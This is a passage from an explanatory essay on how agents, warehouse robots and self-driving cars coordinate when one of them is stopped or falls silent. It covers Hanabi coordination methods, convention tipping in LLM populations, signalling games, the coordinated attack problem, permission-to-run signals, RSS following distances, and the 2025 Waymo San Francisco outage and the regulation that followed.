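Agents that train together often develop conventions that nobody designed, but these can fail with a partner trained elsewhere. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of two strangers who each choose one of ten levers. They are paid only if they choose the same lever. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but a stranger can't tell which. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random earn 0.11 on average, so they do better to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

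Their method, other-play, finds this solution by training each agent with a partner whose equivalent actions have been randomly relabelled. An arbitrary choice among the nine levers then no longer reliably matches the partner's choice. For the same reason, other-play could not produce the rule that north goes first at a perfectly symmetrical crossing, though a designer can announce that rule in advance.

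Researchers usually test such methods on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. In the table, a stranger is an agent from a separate training run of the same method, and the auxiliary task is to predict whether a card is playable.

| Method, two players | With its training partner | With a stranger |
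|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

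The last two rows come from *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021). A level 1 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, so it takes hints literally, but it assumes that everyone will play well from now on. Agents at each higher level interpret past actions as if they came from the level below, which adds conventions gradually. The level 1 agents score nearly 21 without conventions, so conventions add about 3 points in this game.

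Reading a partner's actions literally could be useful when that partner has been stopped. Hu and colleagues mention a possible convention in which a player signals something more urgent by not playing a card that a hint has marked as playable. A partner stopped by an operator would give that signal by accident. A level 1 agent would ignore it, but might still wait for a move that never comes, because it expects good play from then on. This is an inference, because none of these experiments interrupted a player.

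Off-belief learning also has the problem of the equal waiting times. If two agents act at the same moment and two joint actions are equally good, separate training runs may settle on different ones. The remedy is to treat the moves as happening in a fixed order, with each agent learning of the others' moves only afterwards. Because the order can change the resulting policy, designers who train their agents separately still have to agree on it.

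Coordination with strangers becomes harder in larger groups. With three players, other-play scores 17.36 with strangers and off-belief learning scores 23.02. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also finds that other-play agents do poorly with strangers in games of three to five players, while one of the paper's own variants stays above 15 points. Preliminary evidence suggests that language models lose less when teams are mixed. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of one model averaged 14.9 points, teams of a weaker model averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between.

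Hu and colleagues give the example of cars from several firms that meet in traffic and ask which learning rule the firms should agree on. Their approach therefore also depends on an agreement in advance, but about the training method rather than the behaviour. A designed convention has the further advantage that it can cover interruptions even if agents rarely or never meet them in training.

### Conventions among language models

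Some groups keep adapting after deployment, and their conventions can change. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own last five interactions and wasn't told it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one name within 15 rounds. Once a group had agreed, it kept the name indefinitely.

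Ashery and colleagues then limited the choice to two names and added committed agents, which always use the name that the group has not adopted. Below a critical number of committed agents, the population settles into a mixture of the two names, and above it everyone switches. The critical share ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group held. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports one run of one model in which six committed agents overturned a convention held by 24 agents within 162 interactions.

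In the experiments in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), committed agents repeat one action, don't adapt, and give their partners no sign that they are committed. An interrupted agent looks the same to its partners if an operator holds it to one fixed action and there is no interruption flag.

Whether interrupted robots can change a fleet's convention depends first on their fallback behaviour. If the fleet keeps left and interrupted robots pull over to the right, every meeting with one rewards a neighbour for keeping right, and enough of these meetings could switch the whole fleet to the right. If interrupted robots stand still at crossings, their neighbours gain nothing by copying them, but might learn to stop giving way.

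An operator can't rely on the old convention returning when the interruption ends. Flint and colleagues find that a committed group can often withdraw before everyone has switched, and the population will still complete the change. Similarly, the pair in the matching game stayed at the worse match after the interruptions ended. Some conventions are also much easier to overturn than others. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could overturn one convention in favour of another, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

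Committed agents' influence also depends on where they are in the network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which a few agents have many more contacts than the rest. The median critical share was 3% when the committed agents had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. In one model, between 1 and 32 committed agents could overturn some of the weaker conventions. By analogy, robots stopped at a busy junction should influence a fleet more than the same number stopped in side aisles.

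These figures may not transfer to other machines. Passaro and colleagues used choice probabilities that earlier work had extracted from four language models, and the task was only to agree on one of two names. A population would be harder to tip if its agents considered only the payoffs. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 50, switching raises an agent's expected payoff only if more than half of its partners use the other name. Much lower thresholds must come from how the models react to their recent history. In one model that Ashery and colleagues examined closely, an agent that failed to match its first partner switched names 97% of the time. No number of committed agents could tip robots whose rule is fixed in their software.

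### When a convention needs enforcement

The keep-right rule sustains itself, because a robot that keeps left while the others keep right only blocks its own way. The staggered waits at the crossing do not sustain themselves, because a robot can get across sooner by shortening its wait. Suppose the operator has stopped the east robot, and the maker of the west robot has secretly cut its wait from 11 seconds to 3. The west robot now enters at 7 seconds and is across at 11 instead of 21. It doesn't collide with the south robot, which is still waiting, but it delays the south robot's crossing from 17 seconds to 24. The south robot's maker then has a reason to cut that robot's wait to 3 seconds too. If it does, the two robots collide.

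So the waits don't meet Lewis's condition that each agent prefers to follow the rule as long as the others do. They have to be a norm backed by design, law or sanctions. A warehouse owner could fix the waits in a part of the software that neither the makers nor the learning algorithm can change, and test each robot's wait before letting it onto the floor.

Even a rule that everyone prefers to follow may need support if it applies only to interruptions. Robots that keep right every day continue to expect others to do the same. If operators rarely stop a robot, the others get little evidence of how their neighbours behave around a stopped one, and an adaptive robot may unlearn the rule between interruptions. A site could give the robots practice by stopping some of them on purpose.

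## Stop signals that can be lost or misread

At the crossing, the robots had to watch an empty junction for several seconds before they could treat a neighbour as stopped. A signal from the stopped robot would save that time if the others received it and read it correctly. A lost stop signal can cause a collision within seconds, which is a more immediate problem than the distorted learning caused by a lost interruption flag.

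### How a signal gets its meaning

In Lewis's signalling game, a sender knows the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Each state has one correct action, and both players gain if the receiver takes it. Suppose the sender is a robot at the edge of a crossing, either running or stopped, with a lamp it can switch on or off. The receiver is a neighbour that should wait if the robot is running and go if it is stopped.

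The robot has four rules for using its lamp and the neighbour has four for responding to it, which makes 16 combinations. The neighbour always acts correctly in only two of them. In one, a lit lamp means "stopped", and in the other it means "running". Lewis called these two combinations signalling systems. Nothing about the lamp favours either one, so its meaning is a convention, like driving on the right.

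Agents can arrive at a signalling system without a designer. Smaldino (2024) notes in *Signaling* that meanings reliably emerge when the same population interacts repeatedly and has broadly aligned interests. According to Skyrms in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system in simple cases. But Huttegger (2007) finds that a population can also evolve towards partial communication, in which the signals distinguish only some of the states.

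Stop signals are poorly suited to this kind of learning because stops are rare. If 98% of the robots waiting at a crossing have not been stopped, a neighbour that ignores lamps and always waits is right 98% of the time. A stopped robot gains nothing by lighting a lamp that its neighbours ignore, and they gain nothing by watching for the lamp until some robot lights it. It is safer for the designer to fix the signal's meaning in advance.

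### Lamps and slowing down

A neighbour can also learn that a robot has stopped by watching it slow down. Smaldino distinguishes signals, which function to change others' behaviour to the sender's benefit, from cues, which others can use though the sender typically doesn't intend them to. An injured deer's limp is a cue to a wolf. A lamp that lights when the operator stops a robot is a signal, and the robot's slowing down is a cue.

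An interrupted robot always stands still, but robots also stand still for other reasons. Suppose interruptions cause 2% of standstills at a crossing and always last longer than 5 seconds, while only 1% of ordinary standstills last that long. When a robot first stops, the probability that an operator has interrupted it is 2%. If it is still standing there after 5 seconds, the probability is $0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.01)$, or about 67%. A lamp that lights only for interruptions would identify them immediately.

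However, the lamp can fail. If it stays dark in 1% of interruptions, a neighbour that sees a dark lamp after 5 seconds should put the probability of an interruption at only 2%, compared with 67% if there were no lamp. Neighbours are therefore likely to miss an interruption when the lamp fails, so the staggered waits at the crossing should still apply when a robot stands there with its lamp off.

### What a stop signal has to convey

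Neighbours need to know at least three separate things: whether the robot is stopped, whether it will stay stopped, and whether they should stop too. A robot that pauses for a pedestrian will move again in a moment, so its neighbours should wait. One that the operator has shut down for the night will stay where it is, so they should go round it. If a person has fallen in the aisle, all the robots should stop.

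With yes-or-no answers, that makes five messages, one for a running robot and four for the kinds of stop. Neither a single lamp nor the one-bit interruption flag can distinguish all five.

If the signal doesn't specify whether a stopped robot will move again, its neighbours should assume that it may, unless the signal includes a time before which it won't. This may delay them unnecessarily, but it makes them less likely to move into the robot's path if it restarts.

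An order for everyone to stop is harder to convey than the other two facts, because its value to one agent may depend on whether the others obey it. Two robots carrying a long shelf will drop it if one stops and the other drives on.

### Two generals and a messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray described the underlying difficulty in 1978 as the coordinated attack problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no prior plan and can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

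General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. But A doesn't know that, so he won't attack until B confirms. B sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived, and he knows A won't attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on. The generals never attack, even if every message arrives.

This can be proved for every protocol by induction on the number of delivered messages. The proof assumes that the generals follow fixed rules, that they attack together or not at all, and that neither attacks if no message gets through.

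- With no delivered messages, there is no attack, by assumption.
- Suppose that $k$ delivered messages are never enough, but that some protocol leads to an attack after $k+1$. The general who sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also have attacked if it had been lost. Since the generals attack together, the other would have attacked as well. Then $k$ delivered messages would have been enough, which contradicts the supposition.

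Halpern and Moses trace the failure to common knowledge, which Lewis also required for a convention. With $E$ for "everyone knows that", common knowledge of a fact $\varphi$ is an endless list:

$$C\varphi \equiv E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \cdots$$

They prove that whenever the generals attack under a correct protocol, the attack is common knowledge between them. Each delivered message adds at most one level to the list, so no finite number completes it. More generally, if a channel may lose messages, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. With a shared clock, for example, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Two robots with a shared clock can therefore stop together at a time fixed before they set out, but not at a time the operator chooses later and sends over an unreliable radio.

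Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when no message is lost. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly 0.1 seconds, and the sender can't tell which. The sender has to wait 0.1 seconds to be sure that the receiver knows the order, and each further level of "I know that you know" takes another 0.1 seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many such levels, so the sender and receiver never reach it. If they share a clock and the order includes the time it was sent, it becomes common knowledge 0.1 seconds after that time.

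### What the result leaves possible

If the radio may lose messages and a robot that hears nothing drives on, the theorem shows that no protocol can guarantee that the robots with the shelf stop at the same moment. Letting them stop at different times does not help, because Halpern and Moses prove that under the same conditions no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will eventually follow.

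A channel that guarantees delivery within a known time range can limit the gap between the robots' stopping times. If a broadcast reaches every robot between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds after it is sent, and each robot stops on receiving it, they all stop within 0.3 seconds of one another. The designer then has to build a shelf mounting that tolerates that gap.

On an unreliable channel, the robots can still stop together with high probability. In a simple protocol that Halpern and Moses leave to the reader, one robot sends the order several times, then stops at the time stated in the order without waiting for a reply. The other robot stops at that time if it has received at least one copy. If the channel loses each copy independently with probability 10%, the first robot stops alone once in 1,000 attempts with three copies and once in 100,000 with five. These rates don't hold if one obstacle can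 block all the copies.

The operator could also use a single signal that all the agents can see. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drivers at a junction correlate their actions with the colour of a traffic signal. A red beacon above a warehouse floor could coordinate robots in the same way, without needing replies from them. But a robot behind a tall rack might not see the beacon, and the other robots wouldn't know that it had missed the signal.

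### When a neighbour falls silent

Suppose each robot regularly broadcasts that it is running, and one goes quiet. It may have stopped, or its message may be late. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, study this problem for computer processes in a network with no limit on delays, where a process can't tell whether another has crashed or is only "very slow".

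Each process has a failure detector, which lists the processes it suspects have crashed and may be wrong. Completeness requires the detector to eventually suspect every process that has crashed. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still working. A detector can easily satisfy either property alone, completeness by suspecting every process or accuracy by suspecting none.

A typical detector uses a time-out. Every process periodically sends an "alive" message, and if none arrives in time, the detector adds that process to its list. If a message arrives later, the detector removes the process and lengthens the time-out. Suppose the time-out starts at 1 second and grows by 1 second after each mistake, and the longest ordinary gap between messages is 4.5 seconds. The detector wrongly lists that neighbour at most four times, but after the fourth mistake it needs 5 seconds to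 detect a real stop.

Chandra and Toueg design their algorithms so that a wrong suspicion can delay a group's decision but can't make its members reach different decisions. Robots need the same protection. A robot that suspects its neighbour has stopped may look for another route, which is harmless if the suspicion is wrong, but it shouldn't enter the neighbour's path on suspicion alone.

The Isis system, which Chandra and Toueg compare with their own approach, instead removed from its groups any process it suspected had crashed. If the suspicion was wrong, the removal amounted to forcing a working process to crash. Other processes could therefore rely on the list of suspects. To avoid losing working processes by mistake, Isis used long time-outs of more than 10 seconds in the version current at the time.

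Unlike a crashed process, which never recovers in Chandra and Toueg's model, an interrupted robot may resume whenever an operator releases it. If its radio still works, it may also keep sending "alive" while stopped. The robot should therefore send "alive" only when it is free to move.

### Permission to run

If the channel loses a stop order, the robot dangerously keeps driving. The designer can instead have the operator's system send regular permissions and make each robot stop when they cease to arrive, so that losing the channel stops the robot. The operator stops a robot by withholding its permission. This requires a channel from the operator to each robot, but none between robots.

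An example from Halpern and Moses shows why their theorem doesn't cover this. Two processors with synchronized clocks each send "OK" at every tick, as long as they have received every earlier "OK" on time. If the channel loses one, the intended receiver notices at the next tick and sends nothing, and the other processor notices one tick later. Both therefore learn of the failure within one tick of each other, even though the channel is unreliable, because it can't lose a message that was never sent. The impossibility proofs assumed that nobody attacks if no messages arrive, whereas here a missing message triggers the joint action.

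Suppose the operator's system sends one permission a second, the channel loses each one independently with probability 10%, and a robot stops after three misses in a row. Any given run of three permissions has a $0.1^3 = 0.001$ probability of causing a false stop. When the operator withholds permission, the robot stops three seconds after the last permission it received, so it stops a second sooner if it missed the last one sent. However bad the channel is, the robot stops within three seconds of the last permission sent, plus braking time.

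A probability of 0.001 sounds small, but a new run of three ends every second. With loss probability $p$ and a limit of $k$ misses, the average number of permissions sent before a false stop is

$$\frac{p^{-k} - 1}{1 - p}$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $k = 3$ this is 1,110, so each robot stops by mistake about every 18 minutes.

| Misses before a robot stops | Chance of missing a given run | Average time to a false stop | Longest delay of a real stop |
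|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| 2 | 1% | 110 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 0.1% | 18.5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.1 hours | 4 seconds |
| 5 | 0.001% | 31 hours | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 13 days | 6 seconds |

Raising the limit on missed permission signals by one makes false stops about ten times rarer but delays a real stop by a second. At 2 metres per second, a robot with a limit of six misses can travel 12 metres after its permission ends before it begins to brake.

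Sending permissions more often improves the tradeoff between stopping quickly and avoiding false stops. With five permissions a second and a limit of six misses, a real stop takes at most 1.2 seconds, and a false stop happens about every two and a half days. But the false-stop estimate assumes that losses are independent, and radio losses tend to come in bursts. If the overall loss rate stays at 10% but each loss is followed by another half of the time, the chance of missing a given run of three rises from 0.1% to 2.5%. For a run of six, it rises about 3,000-fold. At five permissions a second, a robot that spends two seconds behind a steel rack misses ten in a row. The designer should therefore measure how long reception gaps last on the actual site and set the limit accordingly.

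### Why one agent may still stop alone

Each robot receives its own copy of a permission, so one can miss three in a row while another receives them all. If the losses are independent, 99.9% of false stops in a pair leave the partner running. In a fleet of ten where each robot stops after missing three in a row, a robot stops by mistake about every two minutes, usually alone.

Real stops aren't quite simultaneous either. If one robot receives the last permission and its partner misses it, the partner stops a second earlier. With 10% loss, the two stop at least a second apart in about 18% of real stops. The group therefore still needs an agreed rule for lone stops, like the one at the crossing.

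The robots carrying the shelf can't tolerate one of them stopping alone, so they might also exchange "OK" messages if they can be linked. In its original form, that protocol triggers a stop at the first lost message. With two messages a second and 10% loss, it would halt the pair after about five seconds on average. If each robot instead waits for three misses in a row, one that stops and falls silent brings the other to a halt within three seconds, and the pair halts by mistake about every nine minutes. The mounting then has to tolerate one robot moving for up to three seconds after the other has stopped, or the link has to be faster. A whole fleet linked this way would stop whenever any member did, which is useful if a person has fallen, but one robot with a weak radio could cause unnecessary stops for the whole fleet.

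Starting again is harder than stopping. Silence can't mean "start", or a robot with a broken radio would drive off. The robots therefore face the generals' problem again, and no protocol can guarantee that if one starts, the other will. They can limit the damage by starting slowly. At 5 centimetres a second, a robot that starts alone moves its end of the shelf 15 centimetres before it misses three messages from its partner and stops.

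### Forged and false signals

If the fleet runs until it receives a stop order, an attacker can jam the radio to keep it running or forge an order to halt it. If the fleet runs only while it keeps receiving permission, jamming halts it, but an attacker can keep it running after the operator has tried to stop it by forging a permission or replaying a recording of a genuine one. Each permission therefore needs a cryptographic signature, so that robots can reject forgeries, and a time or serial number, so that they can reject old copies.

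The robots themselves may also have reasons to send false signals, such as lighting a stop lamp to make others keep clear. Smaldino describes a similar case in which the harmless scarlet kingsnake has stripes like those of the venomous coral snake. Predators continue to avoid both as long as coral snakes are common enough. Suppose a neighbouring robot loses 10 points by ignoring a real stop signal and 1 point by respecting a false one. It should respect the signals as long as more than one in eleven is genuine, so they can remain useful even when most are false.

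Smaldino notes that some signals are nearly impossible to fake because they depend on the sender's physical characteristics, as when a nightclub bouncer flexes his biceps. A designer can do something similar by wiring the lamp to the circuit that locks the brakes, out of reach of the robot's software, so that the robot can't light the lamp without stopping.

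## How vehicles cope with a stopped vehicle they cannot talk to

Road vehicles, aircraft and ships often encounter another vehicle nearby that stops or goes silent without explanation. They use conventions and stop signals much like those of the warehouse robots, but backed by law. Self-driving cars are the closest case, because their designers have to choose a fallback behaviour in advance and other road users have to respond to it.

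### Where a self-driving car stops

When a self-driving car can't continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car's software usually triggers the stop without an operator. Developers generally program autonomous vehicles to stop when unsure what to do (Fortune, 2025).

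The definition requires the car to stop but does not specify where. Stopping in its lane takes little more than working brakes, so the car can still do it after most faults. The drivers behind have to brake and then find a way round, which on a two-lane road may mean using the oncoming lane. If there is no way round, everyone behind the car has to wait, including any ambulance.

Pulling over puts more of the burden on the failing car, which needs working sensors and steering to find a space and reach it. Drivers in the next lane may have to let it in, but once it has parked, it is in almost nobody's way.

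Driving on slowly can take the car to a better place to stop, though it is not itself a minimal risk condition because the car is still moving. Meanwhile, other drivers have to cope with an unusually slow vehicle. If the car drives at 5 metres per second towards an exit 500 metres away, it is on the road for another 100 seconds, and traffic moving at 20 metres per second gains 15 metres on it every second. An operator who wanted the car to stop at once also has to wait.

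A fault that disables more of the car generally leaves it with fewer of these choices and makes it rely more on nearby vehicles. Those vehicles can't tell in advance how it will stop, so it is safest for a car behind to assume that the car ahead may brake hard in its lane at any moment.

### A following distance that needs no message

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turn this assumption into a formula. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules they developed at the company Mobileye. A rear car at speed $v_r$ follows a front car at speed $v_f$ in the same direction. The rear car's front bumper must be at least this far from the other car's rear bumper:

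$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the rear car's response time, $a$ is the most it might accelerate during that time, $b_{\min}$ is the least it will brake afterwards, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest it expects the front car to brake. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

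Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds within half a second, might accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and will then brake at at least 5 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

If the front car brakes as hard as it can, it stops after $20^2/16 = 25$ metres. The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it responds, reaching 21 metres per second, and then needs $21^2/10 = 44.1$ metres to stop. It covers 54.35 metres in total, so the gap must be at least 29.35 metres.

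This calculation doesn't depend on a warning, because the response time begins when the front car starts to brake, and the rear car may even be speeding up at that moment. The result is the same whether the front car brakes for a child, because of a fault, or because an operator has interrupted it.

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 29 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 34 m |
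| The front car is already standing still | 54 m |
| The road is wet and the rear car can count on only 3 m/s² | 59 m |
| The rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 60 m |

A car can't always keep the safe gap, for instance when the car ahead slows down, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define a proper response. Once the gap becomes too short, the rear car must start braking within its response time, at $b_{\min}$ or more, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is too short. They prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car ahead. Each dangerous period begins with a gap that is just long enough, and the response ends that period without a collision, so the next one also begins from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a formal verification of the model, including this case.

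The proof places the whole duty on the rear car, which is useful when someone may interrupt the front car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if the front car also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, it could face contradictory duties, because the car ahead of it might be braking. An interrupted car might also be unable to speed up at all. Under the actual rule, each car in a line can deal with its neighbours one pair at a time.

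The formula doesn't include how often the front car brakes. A car that obeys it therefore can't do what Bob's car did, which was to close the gap because Adam brakes less when Bob's car is close.

The guarantee holds only if the front car's fallback brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$, the limit the rear car has allowed for. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has allowed for 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the rear car hits it at about 7 metres per second. A very large $b_{\max}$ would cover every case, but each driver would have to treat the car ahead as stationary, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. The designer of an interruption policy could then limit its braking to the regulators' $b_{\max}$.

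There is also a lower limit on how hard a car must brake. If two cars approach each other in one lane, the model divides the duty to brake between them. A car that coasts to a halt as its fallback does no harm to the cars behind, but it could break the guarantee for the oncoming car.

Even perfect compliance guarantees only that the rear car won't hit the front one. If the front car stays where it is, the rear car may have to wait behind it indefinitely.

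### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before going, and stayed stopped until they got an answer.

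In a filing to its state regulator, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some signals were dark by noon, but Waymo reports that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

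Over the whole period, the fleet logged 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop the car can't end without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on autonomously, and staff or emergency workers had to move it in the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits these figures. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars, since there were about two stops for each car.

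A car that waits for confirmation works like a robot that stops when its permission signal stops arriving. Each car waited as a precaution, and this method had worked during smaller outages. This time, a single cause made many cars request confirmation at once.

Such a system can fail suddenly once requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and usually receive 6. If an outage doubles the requests to 12, the backlog grows by 2 a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 12 minutes. If the cars could resolve half of these requests themselves, no backlog would form.

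Stalled cars can also cause new stalls. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to free them in a particular order. That may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests.

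*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers, counts 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight. The agency had found six on the previous Saturday. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A public transit vehicle was delayed for 41 minutes.

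Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips, but the cars already on the streets still had to be removed. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, apparently mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut, and that its staff probably missed many incidents because they had more urgent work.

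Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, in effect sending every car a message that gives it more context and reduces the number of confirmations it requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these changes would be enough in an earthquake. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would increase its capacity. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks regulators should require proof that a company can handle such an event.

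In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates their passenger service. In May 2026, CPUC staff asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during disruptions. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August. San Diego's transit system had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power cut. CPUC staff replied that the cars' ability to operate safely on public roads was a matter for the DMV.

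### Orders to a whole fleet

Under California's Assembly Bill 1777, emergency officials can send an autonomous vehicle company an emergency geofencing message, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, CalMatters reports. This duty began on 1 July 2026, when the DMV's emergency response rules took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

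Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, police officers, dispatchers and other first responders can send the message by any common method of communication. They can identify the place by a street address, an intersection or coordinates.

In December, the city had sent Waymo "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. about a fire. At 5:43, dispatchers called the company because one of its cars was fully blocking a nearby street, and at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had until 5:34 to direct its cars away.

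However, the two-minute limit applies to when the company must send its instruction, not to when the cars must leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the duty as issuing a direction to the fleet, for as long as the official specifies. A car that is faulty or stuck in traffic could therefore still be in the way after the company has complied. A separate rule may help with such cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* requires a two-way voice link with a 30-second response time, and access to manual override systems so that people at the scene can move a car themselves.

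Here the fallback behaviour is to leave, which can conflict with the reason a car has stopped. A car that stopped because it could not confirm that a dark crossing was safe may receive an instruction to cross it. The designer has to decide in advance whether the instruction or the reason for stopping takes priority. Many cars may also try to leave by the same few streets, so a fleet needs a plan for which cars go first.

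Regulators can also ban a fleet from a whole class of road. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports two incidents that led to the ban. Three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, and the cars still operate on ordinary streets.

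The second incident was a failure to respond properly to a stop signal. Most human drivers understand a line of patrol cars across the lanes as an order to stay behind, even if they have never seen one, but a driverless car has to be taught this. The first incident shows that cars with the same software can make the same mistake together, so one can't be relied on to correct another. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already taken corrective measures after similar incidents in May.

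### Lamps that show automation or intent

The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco had their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail. Hazard lights warn of an obstacle but don't show when the car will move again. Some carmakers and researchers have therefore proposed extra lamps.

Some exterior lamps show only that a car is driving itself. Mercedes-Benz received permission in California and Nevada in 2023 to use turquoise lamps for this purpose. Such a lamp may help a police officer understand why the person behind the wheel is reading, but following drivers can't tell from it whether the car is about to stop.

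A second kind shows what the car is about to do, and most experiments have tested it on pedestrians. De Clercq and colleagues (2019), in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, had 28 people in virtual reality hold down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. They compared a car without a display to cars with front brake lights, a moving light bar, a smiley or the word "WALK". When the car gave way, people felt safe for more of the time with any of the displays than without one, but the displays made no difference when it didn't give way. The text seemed to be the only display that people didn't have to learn.

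In that experiment, the displays were always correct. Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when a display fails. Sixty people each did 50 road-crossing trials in a simulator they could walk around in. In two of these trials, the display indicated that the car would give way, but the car kept going. The first time this happened, 35% of the participants stepped into the road.

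The two experiments suggest that a lamp that is usually right can lead others to pay less attention to the car's motion. Both measured people's reactions to a moving car in a simulator, so they don't show how a self-driving car would respond to a lamp on a stopped one.

### Aircraft that lose contact

A pilot whose radio fails can't stop and wait, so the fallback has to be a way of continuing that others can predict. In the United States, a pilot who loses contact in clear weather must stay in conditions where it is possible to see other traffic, and land as soon as practicable. In cloud, the pilot follows an order of priority that the federal rules set out:

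- the route in the last clearance from air traffic control
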